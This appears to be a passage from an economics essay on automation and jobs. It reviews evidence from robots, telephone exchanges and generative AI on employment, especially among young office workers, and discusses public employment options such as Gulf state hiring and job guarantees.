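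Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Adjusting to Robots* that each robot in Germany eliminated two manufacturing jobs. They also found that productivity rose while wages and labour's share of income fell. Robots there seem to have lowered pay without causing an overall shortage of jobs.

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and employment*, found that falling robot prices in Japan between 1978 and 2017 raised both the number of robots and employment, because the industries that used robots became more productive and expanded. The study used the prices of different kinds of robot. Carmakers mostly need welding robots, and electronics firms need assembly robots, so when welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, carmakers had a reason to buy more that did not depend on how well their cars were selling. According to the technology think tank ITIF (2021),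 if a 1% fall in robot prices leads firms to use 1% more robots, employment rises by 0.28%.

Japan was an unusual case. The research institute RIETI points out that Japanese firms adopted robots very early and that Japanese companies made the robots, so the country also gained any work building them. Some of the extra sales may also have come at the expense of factories abroad.

### Why local losses do not add up to a national total

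All three studies compare places or industries with one another, so they miss the effects robots have on the whole country. Suppose robots eliminate 60 jobs in a car-making town. Cars become cheaper, and people in ten other towns spend the savings on meals and haircuts, creating two jobs in each. Comparing the car town with the others gives an estimated loss of 62 jobs, but the country has lost only 40.

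The comparison can also understate job losses. Suppose the car town's unemployed workers buy less furniture, and each of the ten other towns loses two jobs as a result. The comparison then gives a loss of 58 jobs, but the country has lost 80.

Economists need a model of how goods and money move between places to estimate a national total, and the estimate depends on the model. In a 2017 version of their study, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each new robot reduced employment in its own area by 5.6 workers. The later national figure of 3.3 workers per robot is lower because it allows for gains elsewhere, such as cheaper goods. Dauth and colleagues also used a model from Acemoglu and Restrepo to estimate a national total.

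### What happened to telephone operators

Robots spread gradually through factories, whereas mechanical telephone exchanges eliminated most operators' jobs one city at a time. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T was the country's largest employer. Over the next 20 years, more than half of the telephone network switched to equipment that let callers dial for themselves.

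*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 cities that had switched to dial telephones by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not, all with populations of 100,000 or less. Similar cities switched at very different times, which made it possible to study the effects. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. After a city switched, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80%.

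Many operators changed their names when they married, which made them hard to trace. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find the same women in the next census, then compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in cities that did not. The switch reduced the number who stayed in the job by about a third.

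Operators over 25 were also about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Those still working had moved into occupations that paid roughly 5% less on average than the occupations of operators elsewhere. In a government survey of 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in the meantime and were earning less.

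Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Almost the same share of them worked as would have without the switch, because other jobs grew as operator jobs disappeared. The table shows the change in each occupation's share of young working women, in percentage points. The figures cover only white, American-born women, who made up roughly 90% of operators.

| Occupation | Ages 16 to 25 | Ages 16 to 20 | Ages 21 to 25 |
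|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less, so the youngest women ended up in slightly worse-paid occupations. The estimates are also imprecise. The switch eliminated operators' jobs for about 0.7% of the young white, American-born women in these cities, and Feigenbaum and Gross cannot firmly rule out an equally large fall in the share with work. They also cannot rule out a 10% change in wages, though they found no sign of a general fall.

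Feigenbaum and Gross think employment recovered because employers found new uses for the young women who would have become operators. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before, and the job title "medical stenographer" dates from this period. Cheaper calls do not explain the recovery, because telephone companies usually raised their prices after the switch. Dialling also saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, which makes it a good example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology, one that replaces workers but saves little.

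This recovery depended on the state of the economy. In cities that suffered most at the start of the Great Depression, employment fell after the switch. Employment also did worse in cities with a lot of manufacturing, perhaps because employers there mostly hired men rather than young women.

Older telephone operators lost most from automation in the United States, whereas robots in Germany mostly harmed young people. German factories retrained their existing workers, who were expensive to dismiss, while the American telephone company could give other jobs to only a few of its operators. Employers and labour laws can therefore change who loses from automation, even when the total number of jobs stays the same.

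### The men who left work

The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with jobs is near its record largely because many more women now do paid work, even though a smaller share of men do. AIBM reports that the share of men in this age group who had a job or were looking for one fell from 92% in 2000 to 89% in 2025. In April 2026, 87% of these men had a job.

Since 1976, the share of men aged 25 to 54 who have a job or are looking for one has fallen by about 8 percentage points among those with a high school degree or less and by 3 points among those with a bachelor's degree. Ageing and longer schooling explain little of this drop because the figures leave out younger and older men. Among all men over 16, an ageing population accounts for about five points of the seven-point fall since 2000.

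AIBM attributes the fall since 2000, apart from ageing, mainly to import competition and automation, which reduced demand for men without degrees. It considers more generous disability payments, imprisonment and higher minimum wages smaller causes. Opioids, changing attitudes to work and better home entertainment may also matter, but researchers disagree about how much. AIBM does not estimate how much of the fall each cause explains.

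The 400,000 jobs lost to robots amount to about 0.16% of American adults. Autor and colleagues' estimates for the China shock imply a fall of about 1.3 percentage points in the overall employment rate, roughly eight times as much. The comparison is loose, because the China estimate comes from differences between places, and neither figure covers only men. Computers and other factory machines also replaced workers, so the total effect of technology is probably much larger than 0.16 points.

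Health is the reason men of this age most often give for being out of the labour force. But men have become slightly less likely to give it over the past 30 years, while more now mention caring for others, school or retirement. Worsening health is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall. The causes also overlap. If a warehouse replaces a 50-year-old packer with a machine, and no other employer will hire him because of his bad back, he may apply for disability payments and stop looking for work. Automation, poor health and the payments would all have contributed, so there is no correct way to divide his case among them.

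Conditions in each country also affect employment. According to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026), 86.2% of American men aged 25 to 54 had jobs in the third quarter of 2025. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 87.7%. Many of those countries use similar machines and buy the same Chinese goods, so technology and trade alone cannot explain why American men are slightly less likely to have jobs.

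### Has it always worked out?

People who expect AI to leave total employment intact often cite earlier automation, and the history of the United States as a whole largely supports them. Farming lost nearly all of its share of employment, and no wave of automation since has caused a lasting nationwide shortage of jobs. This is strong evidence against the idea that every job a machine takes permanently reduces total employment.

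The argument that earlier automation worked out is weaker if "worked out" means that the people who lost their jobs recovered. Many older telephone operators did not. Americans without degrees did worse in areas exposed to robots or Chinese imports, and those who kept their jobs often earned less than they otherwise would have. A new job for a younger person ten years later benefits society, but it doesn't replace a former operator's lost income.

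None of these changes was both large and sudden. Farming employed 40% of workers but shrank over about a century. The switch to dial telephones was abrupt, but it took only about 2% of young women's jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross compare the share of women's jobs at risk with the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff. If AI took over office work in general within ten years, the change would be far larger than any equally fast change economists have been able to study.

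A more important difference than speed or size is that, in every earlier case, the machines that took people's old jobs could not do their new ones. Tractors could not work in car factories, so farmhands could find jobs there. Welding robots in Germany could not serve customers in shops, and telephone switches could not take dictation. Displaced workers, or the generation after them, found jobs because there was other valuable work that only people could do.

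If the telephone switch had also been able to type letters, take notes and keep a diary, as AI can now, offices could have used it instead of hiring typists and secretaries. Young women would then have missed out on most of the new typing and secretarial jobs, which made up for about a third of the lost operator jobs in the table. The restaurant jobs would still have been there, but more women would have competed for them, and the pay would probably have been lower. If the machine could also have served meals, few of the replacement jobs would have been left.

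When employment recovered from earlier automation, people had an advantage over machines in new tasks, so those recoveries don't show what would happen without that advantage. Growiec similarly objects that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume people start with an advantage in new tasks. Optimists sometimes reply that nobody in 1900 could have predicted web designers or radiographers, so our failure to name the jobs of 2060 is no reason to doubt that they will exist. That is a good answer to people who ask what the new work could be, but it does not settle whether employers would use people or machines to do it.

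By 1901, the number of horses in English transport had grown for 50 years alongside the railways. Anyone who expected that growth to continue would have been wrong, because engines then took over nearly all of the horses' work.

How useful history is as a guide therefore depends on what AI can do. As long as AI still cannot do most physical work, or work that customers want a person to do, earlier automation gives good reason to expect that displaced office workers, or at least the young people who would have replaced them, will find other jobs, though perhaps at lower pay. If AI and robots become able to learn new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people can, history is a poor guide. People's jobs would then depend on whether computing power stays scarce and how much buyers will pay for a human provider, and earlier automation provides no large-scale evidence on either.

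## What has been measured since generative AI spread

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or pictures on request. Most studies of AI and employment measure changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The same program can do parts of many jobs, including some of the work that displaced people might have moved into. Data since ChatGPT's release give a first look at the effects on employment.

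### The national figures

Total employment in the United States looks normal so far, with 80.7% of people aged 25 to 54 in work. Berger notes that unemployment was 4.03% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025. The employment-to-population ratio for all adults was 59.3%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

Hidden joblessness shows no sign of a surge either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 5.7 million people outside the labour force wanted a job in August, and 441,000 of them were discouraged workers. Both numbers had changed little since July. Counting all 5.7 million as unemployed would raise August's unemployment rate from 4.1% to about 7%.

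U.S. job growth has been slow, averaging 71,000 a month in 2026 and 47,000 a month over the three months to November. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says this is enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration is close to zero and so the country needs few new jobs. This explanation fits less well with hourly pay, which normally rises faster than prices when employers are short of workers but has risen more slowly over the past year.

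A modest effect of AI on employment would not be visible in national totals. If AI had eliminated a million American jobs and none of those workers had found other work, the employment-to-population ratio would be less than 0.4 percentage points lower. Labour force participation fell by 0.5 points between January and August, whatever the causes. AI is also creating jobs, and Rainey credits AI investment with helping factories add 13,000 in November. Economists have therefore looked for an effect among the workers AI seems most likely to replace.

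### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for about one in six workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks. Software developers and customer service staff are highly exposed, unlike nursing aides.

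Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

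A 19% gap does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, or 98 in total. The cost to this age group depends on what would have happened without AI:

- If exposed occupations would have grown by 10% like the others, they would have had about 63 young workers, so AI cost 12 jobs.
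- If the other occupations grew only because they took in people who would otherwise have become programmers or call-centre staff, the total would have stayed at 100, and AI cost two jobs.

Growth among older workers in the same exposed occupations supports the higher figure. But the sample includes only firms that stayed in ADP's records throughout, and these grew faster than the economy as a whole, so 10% growth is a high benchmark.

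Press reports often cite a different figure from the same project, a 16% relative fall for young workers. It appeared in the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which used data to September 2025. The 16% comes from comparing occupations within the same firms, whereas the 19% comes from a simple comparison of growth rates. Measured the simple way, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% 11 months later.

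The researchers' revision is also more cautious. In 2025 they reported that exposure to AI had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before generative AI spread, and that education did not explain the pattern. They now find that some of the divergence began earlier and that the gap shrinks when they account for education. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the revision, adds that the comparisons within firms have become more sensitive to technical choices.

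### Does the gap exist outside ADP's customers?

ADP's customers are larger than the average American employer, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with a Census Bureau household survey, the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell relative to the least exposed group by 13 percentage points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the survey, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

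The two sources agree about office industries (professional, information and financial services), where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. In education, health care and public administration, the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points faster in the most exposed occupations, while the ADP data show it growing 7 points slower. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains part of the difference. Young people may also have found work at small firms that ADP's data mostly miss. The fall in office industries is therefore fairly well established, but the 19% figure probably overstates the gap across the whole economy.

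Using government hiring records, Tucker (2026) found in *You're (not) Hired* that, in most sectors, industries with more exposure to AI hired fewer early-career workers. The timing fits an immediate effect of ChatGPT, but Tucker also found signs that some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in Britain.

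Other studies have found no harm. Johnston and Makridis, cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), used American data to 2024 and found that employment rose in sectors with more exposure. This can be true alongside Tucker's result, since an accountancy firm that wins more clients with AI's help might hire five experienced accountants and two fewer trainees. EIG's earlier *All Quiet on the AI Front* used five measures of exposure and found no clear signs of disruption in employment, job switching or departures from the labour force. The gap among young workers has widened since then.

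### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI were keeping young people out of office jobs, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a rise in the monthly government survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They chose June, July and August because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. They also thought 2026 might be the first year when enough firms used AI for an effect to show.

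Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. The rate rose in June and then started to fall, as in previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. When they included graduates who said they wanted a job but had not been searching, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

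The survey interviews far fewer people than ADP has on its payrolls, so it could miss a small increase in unemployment. It also measures whether graduates have jobs, not which jobs they have. Suppose 100 computer science graduates would normally all become programmers, but this year only 80 do, while ten become teachers and ten work in restaurants. Employment of young programmers falls by 20%, but graduate unemployment stays at zero. The restaurant workers may earn far less than they expected, and neither measure records this. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence that AI had not caused mass joblessness among graduates by August 2026, but weak evidence about whether it had closed off particular careers.

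The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a broader case against blaming AI. Unemployment has risen over the past three years among young workers both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This suggests that something other than AI weakened the overall market for young workers. It does not rule out an effect in particular jobs, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that in occupations with few graduates, too, employment grew in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed.

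### Interest rates, over-hiring, remote work and education

ChatGPT's effect on the hiring of young office workers is hard to measure because it was released soon after other changes that could also have reduced such hiring. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, technology firms had just hired heavily during the pandemic, and many offices had switched to remote work.

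Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, in percentage points. One column uses firms with records since 2018, and the other firms with records since 2021.

| After allowing for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
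|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. Still, the gap kept widening well after rates peaked.

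Over-hiring explains more of the decline. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and since mid-2020 it has fallen by about 30. By November 2022 the relationship between the two groups was roughly what it had been in 2018 and 2019. The remaining 17 points took exposed occupations below that level. A return to normal doesn't explain this further drop, although a slowdown might overshoot. The gap is also nearly the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

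Studies disagree about how much of AI's apparent effect on junior hiring is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, attributed much of it to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with ADP's data and still found an effect of AI. They also found slower growth in AI-exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank telling. Fairlie and Wu, however, found some sign that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire new graduates into jobs that people can do remotely. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work.

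Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that graduates' advantage in finding work has been shrinking since the 2010s, and that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. That figure understates early use because it counts large and small firms equally and misses many workers who tried chatbots on their own. Even so, it is hard to see how AI could explain a fall in hiring during 2022.

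Controlling for education reduces the estimated effect more than controlling for any other rival cause, by half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. The estimate for firms since 2021 is then no longer statistically significant. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But controlling for education could also hide a real effect of AI. Occupations that require degrees rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models have learned, so an occupation's share of graduates is partly a measure of its exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without education as a range, from roughly 9 to 18 points in their main sample.

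### Exposure is different from use

An exposure rating describes what AI could do in an occupation, but employers may not be using it that way. What people ask AI to do is more direct evidence of how it is used. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts requests to its Claude models into those where the user hands over the task and those where Claude helps the user do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these automation and complementary use.

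Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people commonly used Claude to automate tasks. Where automation was one standard deviation more common, a moderate difference between occupations, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower. The effect shrank towards zero for older workers. Where people used Claude to complement their work, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This is the study's strongest evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates and poor schooling would not be expected to vary with how people use Claude. However, the usage data come from one company's users, an AI model classified their requests, and businesses may use other products differently.

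Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and the fall was smallest in the states where people use it least. But states that adopt AI early may also have many of the technology firms that over-hired during the pandemic.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and customer support, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their working time. Their earnings and hours had not changed relative to other workers', and the data could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from late 2023 and late 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks. Comparing users with non-users at work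 also gives little information about people whom employers never hired.

### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

In the ADP data, young people's employment fell because firms hired fewer of them. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and that likelihood fell at least as much where exposure to AI is highest as where it is lowest. German factories adjusted to robots in a similar way.

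Slower hiring quickly affects a narrow age group. A firm that takes on ten 22-year-olds every year, and keeps them, has 40 employees aged 22 to 25. If it starts taking on eight a year, after four years it has 32, or 20% fewer, though nobody has lost a job. Eight years after the change, it also has 20% fewer employees aged 26 to 29. Experienced workers may therefore seem safe now partly because they started their careers before hiring slowed. A smaller gap has already appeared among people aged 26 to 30. It is about 5 points in the sample of firms since 2018 and 7 in the sample since 2021, but only the 7-point gap is statistically significant.

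One possible reason firms still want experienced staff is that AI lacks what people learn on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal, written knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on practice. If AI does lack this knowledge, firms that stop training beginners may later run short of experienced people.

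The adjustment has so far come through jobs rather than basic pay. Young workers' starting pay has no clear link with exposure to AI, and pay rises for people who stayed in exposed jobs were only slightly smaller than elsewhere. This may be because employers are slow to change salaries, or because removing easier tasks and removing harder ones have opposite effects on pay. The payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. None of these studies measures the labour share, so they don't show whether owners are receiving more of exposed industries' income.

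Job adverts signal hiring earlier than payrolls do, but the signal is erratic. The data company Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in adverts between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at 40% in July and 29% in September. Labour demand is unlikely to have changed that much in two months. AI has also made adverts easier to write, so employers may post more of them without intending to hire.

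### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps companies with redundancies, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Its total for November was 75,321, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's figures, gives the part that employers attributed to AI:

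| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| Since 2023 | 214,218 | not given |

The 2026 figure is 160% higher than for the same months of 2025. It is still fewer than one in every thousand employed Americans.

The monthly count depends heavily on a few large companies. November's figure was more than 16 times October's, and that month Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, jumped to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier, so it probably accounts for much of the rise. Those jobs will go over several years, some perhaps through retirement, and the automation may involve conveyor belts and robots as well as language models.

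Employers have a reason to blame AI for layoffs whatever the cause, because investors may prefer hearing that a company is modernising to hearing that its sales are weak. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a scapegoat for cuts that firms wanted anyway, and says it was not good enough to do the jobs in question until December 2025. His firm invests in AI companies, so he too has an interest in whether AI gets the blame. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast recommend that employers who cite AI name the work it changes. Outsiders could then check a claim such as "software now answers 60% of our call centre's customers", which they can't do when a company says only that it is "reorganising around AI". AI might also cause layoffs without doing anyone's work, if a firm cuts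 staff to pay for data centres.

Other firms may keep quiet about AI to avoid angering staff and customers, and layoff announcements leave out small employers and people who were never hired. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that consumer-goods makers and insurers now cite AI, as mostly technology companies once did. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record.

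Total announced job cuts in 2026 are down 41% from 2025, but more than half of the fall comes from government, which announced mass dismissals in 2025 and far fewer since. The fall is therefore not evidence that AI is harmless. Technology firms, which are central to the debate about AI, announced 16% more cuts than in the same months of 2025.

In a YouGov survey in August 2026, about 3% of American workers said they had lost a job because of AI. That would be roughly five million people, more than 20 times the number of job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Some of the difference could be freelancers who lost clients and applicants who blame AI for a rejection, whom Challenger's count would not include. But people who lose a job often cannot know why, and a few careless answers could greatly change a figure as small as 3%.

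### Forecasts of job losses

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 11% in just over three and a half years. At that pace, employment would take about 21 years to halve. For his forecast to come true, the decline would have to speed up sharply by 2030. That is possible, because AI has improved greatly since June 2026, when the data end.

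Even if Amodei were right, national employment might not collapse. If half of the young workers in the two most exposed groups lost their jobs, that would be about 28% of all workers aged 22 to 25. That age group makes up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so total employment would fall by less than 3% even if none of those who lost jobs found other work. The national decline would be about the size of a recession, though it would be a disaster for that generation of office workers.

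Other executives disagree, as Fairlie and Wu's collection of their statements shows. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried in 2026 that the year's graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession, but the summer figures did not show this. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected AI to have displaced more people by now. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of its chips for AI, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Knowing what their products can do gives executives no special insight into how many programmers or clerks their customers will employ.

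Expert panels have so far forecast AI's capabilities more clearly than job losses. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates by which AI might outperform professionals, but these are not forecasts of when employers will stop hiring them. Berger expects unemployment to keep falling into at least early 2027 and the number of jobs to grow slowly.

### When there is no unexposed group

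All of these data describe an economy in which AI does some tasks and people still do most of the work. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise before they collapse, so a calm labour market at this stage does not show whether a collapse is coming.

Young people who might have become programmers or customer service staff seem to have found enough other work to keep graduate unemployment near its usual level, as the history of telephone operators would lead one to expect. This adjustment depends on there being job openings in occupations that AI has barely affected, such as nursing aide.

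Most of these studies estimate AI's effect by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones. If AI and robots halved employment in both groups, a study that relied only on this comparison would find no effect. As machines spread into care, building and cleaning, the comparison would become less informative just when job losses became more serious. Economists would then have to rely on the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs and on the pay that employers offer for the same work.

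## Whether the state could employ the people firms do not

If private employers wanted far fewer people, governments could still hire the rest. Unlike a firm, a government can fund work for people who cannot pay, such as caring for poor pensioners, and work that nobody can charge for, such as clearing the undergrowth that fuels wildfires.

The journalist Robert Kuttner argues in The American Prospect that automation causes mass unemployment only where societies leave the adjustment to markets. He lists work that still needs doing, such as teaching children and replacing decayed infrastructure, and wants taxes on wealth to pay for it. He cites the Second World War, when public investment paid for new automated technology and still created more work for people. But the machines of the 1940s could do little of the work that governments were buying. If machines could teach and nurse for a tenth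 of the cost, a government that hired people would be choosing to pay more, and voters would have to keep agreeing to it.

In the invented town of 100 workers, where machines do everything except care, 60 people have no private job at a $10 wage floor. They could each still provide care worth between $4 and $10 an hour. If the state hired them all at $15 an hour, it would spend $900 every hour, and residents would get about $420 worth of care.

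### How governments can create jobs

The simplest method is for the state to hire more teachers, nurses and carers. This can also raise private pay, because fewer people compete for the remaining private jobs. If the town had no wage floor and the state hired 30 people to look after parks, the other 70 could earn $7 an hour in care instead of $4.

Under a job guarantee, the state offers a job to anyone who wants one, so it doesn't control how many people it employs. The guaranteed wage becomes a floor for private employers, because workers can leave for the public job. If the town guaranteed jobs at $15, households that had been paying $10 would have to match that wage or lose their carers. Fewer than 30 private jobs would remain, and the state would have to employ more than 70 people instead of 60. At $8, with no higher minimum wage, it would need to employ only 40.

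Wage subsidies instead raise private demand for labour, because the state pays part of the cost of each worker. In the town, the last carer is worth $4 an hour to a household, so a subsidy of $6 would bring all 100 people into private jobs at $10. It would cost $600 an hour, including $240 for the 40 carers whom households would have hired anyway. The state could subsidise only new staff, but employers would then have a reason to replace existing staff. Subsidies are also a bad way to help people like the insurance clerk whose mistakes cost more than his corrections are worth, because the state would be paying the company to tolerate his mistakes.

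A government can also require a person in certain roles. If the law requires a pharmacist to hand over every prescription, pharmacies will keep hiring pharmacists however good the machines are. Customers then pay for the jobs through higher prices. Voters may support such laws for moral reasons, as many would support a law requiring human judges. But a law that requires only a signature protects few jobs, because one person can sign hundreds of documents a day. Companies may also move the work to countries without the rule.

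### Oil income in the Gulf

The closest real case is in the six Arab states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Ahmed (2012), in *Meeting the Employment Challenge in the GCC*, noted that oil and gas employed less than 3% of the region's labour force. The industry brings in a great deal of money but creates few jobs, as AI might. Governments have shared some of the money by hiring citizens, while private firms have mostly hired foreigners.

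Some states already employ most of their working citizens. About 127,000 Qataris were in the labour force in 2024, with 70% in government departments, 12% in state-owned companies and only 8% in private firms, according to *Qatar* from GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration. More than 99% of workers in Qatar's private firms were foreign. In Kuwait, 80% of working citizens had public-sector jobs in June 2026, according to GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026).

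The next table gives the number of citizens working in private firms. Most of the figures come from GLMM's *GCC*, and the latest one for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) comes from Ata's *More than 190,000 Emiratis now employed by UAE private sector* (2026).

| Country | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 11,671 (2015) | 10,223 (2024) |
| Kuwait | 70,239 (2015) | 73,741 (2024) |
| Bahrain | 101,198 (2015) | 113,229 (2022) |
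| Oman | 352,735 (2020) | 404,716 (2024) |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,703,973 (2018) | 2,408,160 (2024) |
| UAE | 34,510 (2020) | over 190,000 (mid-2026) |

The number of Kuwaiti citizens working for private firms grew by about 3,500 in nine years, while the number in government jobs grew by about 101,000, according to GLMM's *Kuwait*.

These figures don't prove that private firms have no use for citizens, because good public jobs attract people who could work elsewhere. Suppose a government office pays citizens $4,000 a month, while a private firm would gain $2,500 a month from an accountant's work and can hire a foreigner for $1,500. The public salary raises citizens' reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept, above what the firm can afford, so no citizen takes the private job even though many could do the work. Some people may also stay out of work while they wait for a public job.

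Saudi Arabia's experience suggests that policy can move citizens from public to private jobs. Arab News' *Private sector dynamism driving labor market growth in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that 52.8% of employed citizens worked in the private sector by mid-2025. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of jobseekers who would consider only public jobs fell from 60% to 10% among men and from 48% to 22% among women. The economist Tim Callen credits reforms that encouraged Saudis to take private jobs and gave employers stronger reasons to hire them.

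In the UAE, private employment of citizens grew under legal hiring targets. According to the UAE government, companies that missed their target had to pay 6,000 dirhams a month for each citizen they were short from 2023, and the charge rose by 1,000 dirhams a year to reach 9,000 dirhams (about $2,450) in 2026. At that rate, a firm that would lose $2,000 a month by employing a citizen is better off hiring one than paying the charge. Such jobs count as private, but some exist only because of the law.

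Public employment on this scale has drawbacks. The IMF (2015) warned that the Gulf's economic model had led to a high public wage bill and weak productivity growth. Oil money may not be enough to keep paying for these jobs. In 2025 the IMF judged that Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia would need to cut spending or raise revenue by about 6% to 18% of their non-oil output over the medium to long term.

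The Gulf is an imperfect guide to what a large country could do with income from AI. Qatar's 2.1 million foreign workers do most of the private-sector work and hold down what a citizen could earn from it, much as machines would. But Qatar reserves its generous public jobs mainly for citizens, who make up 6% of the workforce. In the United States, 80% of everyone who had a job in January 2017 would be about 120 million people. Gulf governments also own the oil and gas, whereas most governments would depend on taxing AI companies, which can move their profits abroad.

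### Trials of guaranteed jobs

The best evidence on job guarantees in a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian town that includes Marienthal. A famous 1930s study described how people in Marienthal lost their sense of purpose after the main factory closed. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every Gramatneusiedl resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the trial, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

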